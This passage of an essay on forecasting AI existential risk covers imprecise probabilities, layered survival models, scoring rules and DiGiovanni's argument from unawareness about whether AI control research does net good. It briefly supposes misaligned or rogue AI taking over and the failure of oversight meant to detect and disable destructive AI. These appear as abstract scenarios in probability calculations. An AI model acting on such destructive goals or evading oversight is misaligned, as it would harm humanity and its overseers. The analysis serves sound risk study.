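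Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages overestimates, because it gives a forecaster an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but only a tiny one for exaggerating a rare risk.

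### Replies

An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", which readers interpret in very different ways. Numbers also let us follow a changing situation. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had an answer within weeks, and invasions have many precedents, so the example shows little about forecasts of an unprecedented event that nobody could score afterwards.

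The employee's remarks on conditional estimates are more persuasive. Suppose someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers, which the employee made up as an illustration, contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in a hundred thousand, ten times her original estimate. Nobody could have caught that mistake if she had only said "very unlikely".

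Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if forecasts are this unreliable, nobody can confidently say that either. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may justify a presumption against restrictions, but it isn't evidence about whether they raise or lower the risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related point that a danger can kill us even if we can't estimate it well.

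Narayanan and Kapoor do favour forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because these events are common enough to reveal who is good at predicting them. Narayanan has since co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects monthly forecasts of this kind from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to account for 7% of US electricity use and to assist in 18% of working hours by 2030.

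### How imprecision compounds

Forecasters often split a hard question into easier ones. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this with a model of four layers of protection. Humanity survives if technical barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (T), if we ban the research that would make it so (C), if powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us (A), or if we can reliably detect and disable AI that has destructive goals (O). Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail:

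P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each layer has a 0.5 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Now suppose the evidence supports only a range of 0.5 to 0.9 for each layer. The range for the total widens with every layer:

| Layers that must fail | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest ÷ lowest |
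|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 10.5 |

Someone who instead spreads her confidence evenly over each range, and treats the four layers as independent, gets a much narrower result. Her average is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, and most of her probability lies within 0.08 of it, because the extremes require all four values to fall near the same end of their ranges. A set of credences doesn't weight the values in each range, so it doesn't make the extremes unlikely.

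Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises further problems for the model. Oversight of powerful AI may depend on aligned AI. If half the ways oversight could succeed require alignment, its chance of success once alignment has failed falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third kind of oversight relies on a research ban, the total risk becomes 10.4%. Grossi again applies the principle of indifference by giving equal credence to each kind of oversight, and dividing oversight into different kinds would give a different risk.

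Grossi also considers the catch-all, the hypothesis that covers every possibility one has not thought of, which here means all the other ways humanity might survive. If we treat it as a fifth layer with a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it instead contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. We don't know how many there are, so he concludes that we probably cannot give the risk a number or even a range.

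This conclusion is too strong. Unknown ways of surviving can lower the estimate towards zero, but they cannot raise it above the chance that all four known layers fail. With the figures in the table, the risk therefore still has an upper limit of 0.66, but no lower limit above zero.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to a similar objection from Leonard Dung, accept that their model gives only an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far off. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and the list will rarely omit the real reason for an absence. But hosts know this from experience of many parties, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. The concession also weakens their claim that the risk is at least about 5%, since an upper bound cannot establish a minimum. To support that claim,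 they must also assume that the four layers cover most of the ways we might survive.

Grossi's last worry is that a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave humanity worse at overseeing AI, because work on control would slow down too. The formula can accommodate this because it already includes the probability that oversight fails given that the ban has failed. Forecasters who agree with Grossi should raise that probability.

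### Putting prices on imagined catastrophes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually convey deep uncertainty through narrative or a few scenarios, without modelling it explicitly. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine narrative scenarios with explicit modelling. They borrow from terrorism insurance, where the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One of the government's scenarios is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and wind direction.

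In their proposal, an agency writes a similarly detailed story about an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency multiplies the two figures, adds the result to the expected losses from catastrophes that have already occurred, publishes everything and starts on a new story. If the underwriters expect a particular attack once in 500 years and put the damage at $500 billion, the attack adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on past events, and has only a one in four chance of thinking of this attack, will on average miss $750 million of that.

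Carpenter and colleagues prove that such analysts underestimate expected losses, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates. They assume that errors in the estimated damage average out to zero, which no one can check for events that have never happened. The procedure therefore does more to address unawareness, which means not having conceived of some outcomes or only in outline, than to address the lack of grounds for exact probabilities. Each round takes one event out of the catch-all, but the procedure doesn't measure what remains. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that regular speculation could even make analysts overconfident about what remains.

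### What a forecaster should publish

A single number doesn't show how much of an estimate comes from evidence and how much from guesswork. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you go by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6 and its "Plausibility" is 4/6. In this case, these are the lowest and highest probabilities in your representor. Lohn warns that they don't always have this meaning once an analyst combines conflicting expert estimates.

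For AI risk, he suggests asking experts for three figures that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. He applies this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. The sceptics' three figures might be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the worried group's might be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two gives the published probabilities. The two groups could therefore agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody knows whether they do, because the study didn't collect these three figures.

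Lohn admits that these figures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable and that different rules for combining experts give different results. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1. If each expert instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. An analyst who has only the experts' percentages cannot tell which result is right.

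Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) describes a related problem in conversations about AI risk. One person says her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%. The other replies that nobody can be so confident about something unprecedented, and they then argue about the theory of knowledge instead of AI. Ngo thinks the first person is often reporting what her model of the world implies, while the second expects a figure that allows for flaws in the model. He advises people to describe the model ("I see very few ways in which we survive") and, if they give a number, to say how much it allows for unknowns.

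Ngo prefers a format similar to Lohn's. Someone might report 60% catastrophe, 10% survival and 30% unknown. In practice, he says, people often add the unknown part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof, which here would give 60% catastrophe and 40% survival. But uncertainty about one's model need not favour survival. As a commenter on Ngo's post pointed out, if we can't predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities, making them safe may be harder. Keeping the unknown part separate avoids having to decide in advance which side it favours.

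Forecasters should also state what they assume about policy. A low estimate can mean that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it. Conditional forecasts make some assumptions explicit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

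### Why scoring rules don't reward an honest range

Forecasting tournaments score forecasts for accuracy, and organisers choose the score so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is p expects a penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. A score is strictly proper if reporting one's actual credence is always the only way to get the best expected score.

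Narayanan and Kapoor note that this definition assumes an exact belief. A forecaster with a distribution over several probabilities does best by reporting the average. But if she has only a set of credences, say from 0.01 to 0.5, each number in that range is the best report according to the matching credence, so maximality permits her to report any of them.

Letting the imprecise forecaster report her whole range, "0.01 to 0.5", doesn't solve the problem. If a score is strictly proper for people with exact credences, someone with a credence of exactly 0.3 must expect a better score from reporting "0.3" than from reporting that range. Since 0.3 is also in the imprecise forecaster's set, the honest range doesn't have a better expected score under every credence in her set, and maximality permits her to report "0.3" instead.

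She may instead follow the worst-case rule and minimise her highest expected penalty. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 whatever the probability is. Under the credence of 0.5, an honest range must have a higher expected penalty than that, or the score would not be strictly proper for someone with exactly that credence. So she reports 0.5, and her forecast looks the same as one from someone who is sure the chances are even. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. They found a scoring rule that works for forecasters who follow the worst-case rule, but it needs further scores to break ties.

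These results concern incentives and don't show that ranges are uninformative. For extinction, the usual incentives are weak because nobody would be alive to receive a reward if it happened. The 2022 tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Now that its medians are public, forecasters in a similar tournament could do well by staying close to them. A forecaster can still publish a range with her reasons and let tournaments score her on milestones.

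### Deciding with an imprecise risk

An imprecise estimate can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, r, is between 1% and 50%, the loss would be 1,000 units, and some safety measure is known to cut the risk by a tenth. The measure saves 0.1 × r × 1,000 = 100r units in expectation, which is between 1 and 50. If it costs 0.5 units, its net value is between 0.5 and 49.5, so adopting it is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range. This measure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

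If the measure costs 10 units, its net value ranges from −9 to +40, so the comparison is indeterminate. Maximality permits either adopting or rejecting the measure. The worst-case rule requires adopting it, because the lowest expected value is −460 with the measure and −500 without it. The measure breaks even when the risk is exactly 10%, so a forecaster can help most by addressing whether the risk is above or below that figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's essay on AI risk, argues for both of the responses its title names. Research is valuable here if it can move the whole range of risk estimates to one side of 10%.

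The example also shows why a forecaster may need to publish more than an interval. Without the measure, the risk is between 1% and 50%, and with it, between 0.9% and 45%. These intervals overlap almost completely, so someone who sees only them can't tell that the measure helps. The full set of probability functions shows that it does, because each function gives the risk both with and without the measure, and the risk with it is always a tenth lower.

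Larger stakes can settle the expensive case too. If the loss is 1,000,000 units, even a 1% risk makes the measure worth 1,000, which exceeds its cost of 10. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. But the calculation works only if the lowest probability in the range is above zero, which the catch-all makes hard to defend. If the range starts at zero, the measure has a negative net value at that end, however large the loss would be. The calculation also depends on the measure lowering the risk at all, which people who are clueless about its long-run effects may doubt.

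## Can we tell whether AI safety work does more good than harm?

Most people who do or fund AI safety work assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe and that lowering this risk is good. DiGiovanni argues that neither assumption is secure enough to show that the work is better than doing nothing, once we count all its consequences. He set out the argument in a series of essays in June 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It rests on unawareness, meaning that some outcomes of our actions have never occurred to us and we can picture others only vaguely.

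### The argument from unawareness

Someone who is merely uncertain can describe every outcome that matters but doesn't know which one will happen. Suppose action B saves two more lives than action A in one possible world, and A saves one more life than B in another world that is three times as likely. A then has the higher expected value. An impartial altruist would have to compare complete histories of the future in this way, including the welfare of every being in them, and nobody can describe even one such history. We have only descriptions such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover histories of very different value, and some histories fit no description we have thought of. These gaps can matter a great deal, because someone who had never heard that an AI might have goals its makers did not intend could favour building superintelligent AI quickly to protect against other catastrophes.

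DiGiovanni's argument has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise. The normative premise is that impartial altruists may prefer A to B only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value. They may rely on a rule of thumb only if they have reason to think it tracks that expected value. The conceptual premise is that if their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect their idealised selves to rank A above B, below it or equal to it. A and B are then incomparable for them, and they shouldn't force a comparison with an exact number or a best guess. The empirical premise is that our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse. It follows from these premises that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action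 to another.

In September 2026, DiGiovanni corrected some misreadings of his position. He doesn't require anyone to know what the idealised judge would think, or to have a formal model. He also accepts that there are real altruistic reasons to fund good causes. But he thinks we have positive evidence that the considerations we have missed or only half understand are important and point in both directions, so we can't say which side is stronger. He thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

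### Expected value under unawareness

To make this precise, DiGiovanni replaces expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value" (UEV), which he builds in four steps:

1. List the hypotheses we have thought of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and add the catch-all.
2. Divide each hypothesis into finer versions. After a takeover, for instance, the AI might cooperate with other civilisations or fight them.
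3. Give each finer version an exact value. Represent our beliefs by a set R of probability functions over all the finer versions, given the action we choose.
4. Calculate the action's expected value under each function in R. The UEV is the set of results.

If f stands for a finer version and v(f) for its value, then:

UEV(A) = { Σ P(f | A) × v(f), for every P in R }

Suppose a takeover could take two specific forms, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 (these numbers are invented), and that the probability functions in R give the second form a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 if a takeover happens. The expected value of a takeover then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. DiGiovanni compares actions by maximality, so action A is better than action B only if A has the higher expected value under every function in R.

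The catch-all, which covers the possibilities we haven't noticed, is especially hard to value. Suppose we favour campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, and then realise that such a campaign could help a misaligned AI take over by winning it human sympathy. This discovery should affect what we think about the possibilities we still haven't noticed, but how much depends on how likely we were to make it, given what else remains to be found. Nobody knows how to estimate that likelihood, because the ideas we come across depend on our interests, our reading and the people we talk to.

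We could try to replace the catch-all with exhaustive categories, based on whether alignment succeeds, whether one group or several control AI, and so on. But ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, each of which would still cover futures of very different value.

A reader of the series replied that the story about digital minds is implausible, and that if people have searched hard for better objections and found none, there probably aren't many. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was, and earlier searches missed a lot. For example, early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies that are building it.

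### A worked example

DiGiovanni applies the model to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four lasting outcomes, and that the research matters only by changing their probabilities. Rogue AI colonises space in the first outcome, benevolent humans in the second, and malevolent humans in the third. The fourth covers everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space. He scales value so that the rogue AI outcome is worth between 0 and 1.

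All the inputs are his own guesses, and he calls them wild. In one version, the benevolent human future is worth 2.0. In another, it is worth 0.2 and nothing else changes:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution if the benevolent future is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
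| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | 0 | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research lowers the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points in both versions, but it is good overall in one and bad in the other. With these probabilities, it does more good than harm only if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42. DiGiovanni's range for that value is 0.2 to 2.

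The reversal depends heavily on the 0.7. If a rogue AI future is worth nothing, the net effect is positive across the whole range for the benevolent future, from +0.0018 to +0.0198. DiGiovanni argues for a higher figure on the grounds that some human motives are frightening, and that humans might reflect or cooperate less than AIs before permanently settling on their values. Readers who are confident that a rogue AI future would be worthless can reject this version of the example.

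It is also uncertain whether safety research brings about the outcome it aims at. DiGiovanni, who credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä, calls an intervention "outcome-robust" if its target is good all things considered, and "implementation-robust" if it moves the world towards that target without side effects that outweigh the benefit. For example, control research might make companies complacent, speed up AI development or worsen a race that ends in war.

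Another pair of estimates illustrates this doubt. The values are 0 for rogue AI, 0.6 for benevolent humans, −0.1 for malevolent humans and 0.5 for the other futures. In both estimates, the research raises the probability of the benevolent-human outcome by 0.010 and of the malevolent-human outcome by 0.005. If it also lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 and of the other futures by 0.010, its net effect is +0.0005. If it instead raises the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 and lowers that of the other futures by 0.020, its net effect is −0.0045.

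The arithmetic shows only that the sign of the result depends on the inputs. DiGiovanni's conclusion that control research and doing nothing are incomparable also requires that both positive and negative estimates be reasonable.

### Greaves and MacAskill's objection

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill deny that reasonable estimates vary so much. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they say they don't think any reasonable representor includes a function on which money spent on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. That minimum is well below what bednets achieve, which is about one life per $4,500. On Bostrom's figure for the number of future lives at stake, which Mogensen uses, saving 0.001 lives corresponds to lowering extinction risk by one in ten billion billion. Almost any function on which the money lowers the risk at all would meet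 the minimum, so the disagreement is mainly about whether there is a reasonable function on which the money raises the risk.

DiGiovanni thinks Greaves and MacAskill understate how easily such efforts can backfire. If early warnings about AI may have helped start the race to build it, a credence function on which some safety spending does net harm doesn't seem unreasonable. This makes the minimum hard to defend for AI safety spending in general, though it may be easier to defend for particular projects with few side effects. But nobody has a theory of how wide a representor should be, so neither side can prove its case.

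Greaves and MacAskill address unawareness in the version of their paper in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They say that a more detailed description of the possibilities might change our decision, but so might learning which possibility is actual, and neither makes it irrational to act on what we now believe. They suggest assigning a probability and a value to a catch-all for the possibilities that no description covers. They add that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realising how much science would matter. DiGiovanni objects that they don't explain where the catch-all's value comes from. An orthodox Bayesian would reply that it comes from judgement, like any other prior, which leads back to the dispute over whether an exact credence is arbitrary when there is so little evidence.

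### Five ways to restore a ranking

The effects we haven't thought of might cancel out, as the remote effects of helping an old lady across the road do. DiGiovanni replies that we have conflicting evidence about them. Past technologies suggest that unforeseen harms tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits. But a bias towards inaction may make reasons against acting easier to notice, in which case the reasons we've missed would tend to favour acting. Nothing suggests that these two considerations balance exactly, and even if they did, each new discovery would upset the balance. This argument succeeds against the claim of exact symmetry, but a Bayesian can give up that claim and estimate whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance.

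The considerations we know of could be a biased sample of all those that matter, in several ways. If the sample were fair and most of it favoured AI safety work, the rest probably would too, and that might be enough to judge that the work does more good than harm. But not knowing the direction of the overall bias is no reason to assume it is zero.

Past success is a possible source of firmer evidence. In an example from the essayist Brian Tomasik, an altruist in 1800 could have done well by promoting peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions, so perhaps these are still good bets. DiGiovanni replies that economic forces and human biology determined how well people lived over the next two centuries, whereas superintelligent AI and the settlement of space may determine how the far future goes. Those two centuries also look worse if we count the animals in factory farms.

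DiGiovanni considers near-term lock-in one of the strongest responses in theory. If AI will soon fix the course of the future, we need only influence a few events in the coming years, and their effects will last. He answers that an event can be close and still be unlike anything we have experienced. Ranking the outcomes correctly is also not enough. Suppose a project moves ten percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and one point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7, the benevolent one 0.8 and the malevolent one −0.5, the net effect is 0.10 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1.2, or −0.002. If the malevolent future is worth 0.1 instead, the net effect is +0.004. The sign of the net effect changes even though both sets of values rank the outcomes in the same order and the project mostly does what it should.

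The remaining proposal is to leave the decision to wiser successors and build up their capacity to act. Some ways of doing this are conspicuous, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, and these have large side effects. Helping the United States win the race to build advanced AI, for example, might strengthen liberal democracy but also make misaligned AI more likely. Saving money and doing research quietly are less risky. DiGiovanni still worries that the money might have gone to a valuable project that couldn't wait, or that more reflection might lead to a worse plan. He admits that these worries look like quibbles, but thinks this is only because people give intended effects too much weight. This is his least convincing reply, because it relies on maximality, which lets one pessimistic probability function block a preference. Critics of the rule find that feature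 the hardest to accept.

He has a better point about what successors could achieve. Suppose they find a project worth 1 under both of two functions, while the project they would otherwise choose is worth 5 under one and −5 under the other. Only the new project is better than doing nothing. But the two projects are incomparable, because each is better under one of the functions, so the discovery gives them no reason to switch.

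*The learning trap*, an essay from July 2026, warns against treating inaction as the safe choice. If safety work and the status quo are incomparable, then the status quo isn't better either. In the essay's simulations, agents that always fall back on the default achieve nothing in settings where actions produce feedback, though they could have matched an ideal Bayesian. DiGiovanni grants that exploring is worthwhile if there is enough time. But nobody knows how much time there is, and exploring may do harm along the way.

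### Intuitions and everyday decisions

The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis points out that good forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, even when they guess quickly, and argues that our guesses about which actions do more good deserve some trust for the same reason. DiGiovanni answers that wars and elections involve fairly familiar mechanisms. An altruist also has to compare the tiny chance that her project prevents an AI takeover with the tiny chance that it causes one, and there is no evidence that anyone can do this accurately.

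Being right more often than not is also not enough if the mistakes do much more harm than the successes do good. A person who does 1 unit of good 55% of the time and 2 units of harm 45% of the time does 0.35 units of net harm on average. If her intuitions still favour safety work after she allows for this, a Bayesian will say she should follow them, but DiGiovanni will say that a weak signal cannot settle a comparison between incomparable options, just as a few thousand extra signatures could not settle the question of an AI pause. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't decide the matter for anyone who accepts imprecise credences.

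The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that some actions are obviously better than others, so an argument that denies this must contain a mistake, even if we can't find it. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which action has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing effects we barely understand. Neither can settle the disagreement on neutral grounds. The strong conviction that it would be good to stop AI from killing everyone may also come partly from loyalty to people now alive, which DiGiovanni's argument doesn't challenge.

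Ngo objects that everyday decisions have the same defects. Nobody has a complete model of what will happen if she eats a sandwich, yet she isn't clueless about whether to eat it. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. We understand sandwiches well and have eaten many, so filling in the missing details differently wouldn't change the decision. In his view, a comparison becomes too coarse when it depends on arbitrary choices about those details. This answers the charge that his argument would make every decision impossible, but he still has to show that decisions about AI safety depend on such arbitrary choices.

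### The 2026 essays

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the EA Forum's competition drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". A prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding reply remains open. The judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a philosopher who helped develop bracketing, so their verdict is weak evidence that the replies fail.

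In his shortlisted entry, Jim Buhler uses a story about a train to look for the point where we can no longer tell whether an action does more good than harm. At the first stop, passengers decide not to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Further along, they prevent a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity, then prevent a US president from launching a nuclear attack, and later try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Side effects matter more at each stop. For instance, humanity might survive a nuclear war and be more careful afterwards. The last stops include general efforts to build an AI safety community.

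Buhler concludes that the empirical premise can't hold for every conceivable choice, since we do know not to press the button. It may still hold for every choice that anyone actually faces. A character in the story thinks so, but can't say exactly what separates the choices where the premise holds from those where it doesn't. A vague line can still be real, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap. But DiGiovanni's premise covers every real pair of actions, and one example about AI control cannot establish that.

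The philosopher Nicholaos Jones questions the normative premise, arguing that impartiality doesn't require anyone to consider all possible consequences. A judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias, and a comparison can be impartial in the sense that it doesn't matter who receives which benefit. Jones is right that the word "impartial" doesn't impose this requirement, but longtermists accept it because they think distant effects matter as much as near ones. His objection therefore helps an altruist with a narrower aim more than it helps someone who defends AI safety work by its effects on the far future.

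Another philosopher, Marc Moffett, argues that the benefits of some actions tend to last. Education makes further learning easier and helps people notice their mistakes, and even selfish people have strong motives to prevent severe harm. These are real reasons to expect education to remain beneficial, but it also speeds up technology, including AI. Moffett also argues that when altruistic reasons don't settle a choice, an altruist may flip a coin and still be acting altruistically. That defends her choice but gives her no reason to think it does more good than the alternative.

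The winning essay, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), accepts imprecise credences but argues that some preferences are still justified. It relies on the result that, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best under any function, some random mixture of other actions is better under all of them. An altruist is then justified in preferring the mixture to that action. Thornley recommends choosing actions that are uniquely best under at least one function.

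Finding those actions is difficult. Thornley proposed ruling out any action that we couldn't, on ideal reflection, rank above all its close variants. A $5.00 donation would fail this test, because it is hard to see how we could rank it above both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that failing to beat its variants doesn't make a donation worse than something else, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. The remaining question is whether we could, on ideal reflection, rank an action at least level with every alternative, which he admits is much harder to answer. Clifton adds that being best under one function is only weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one function and a terrible choice under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.
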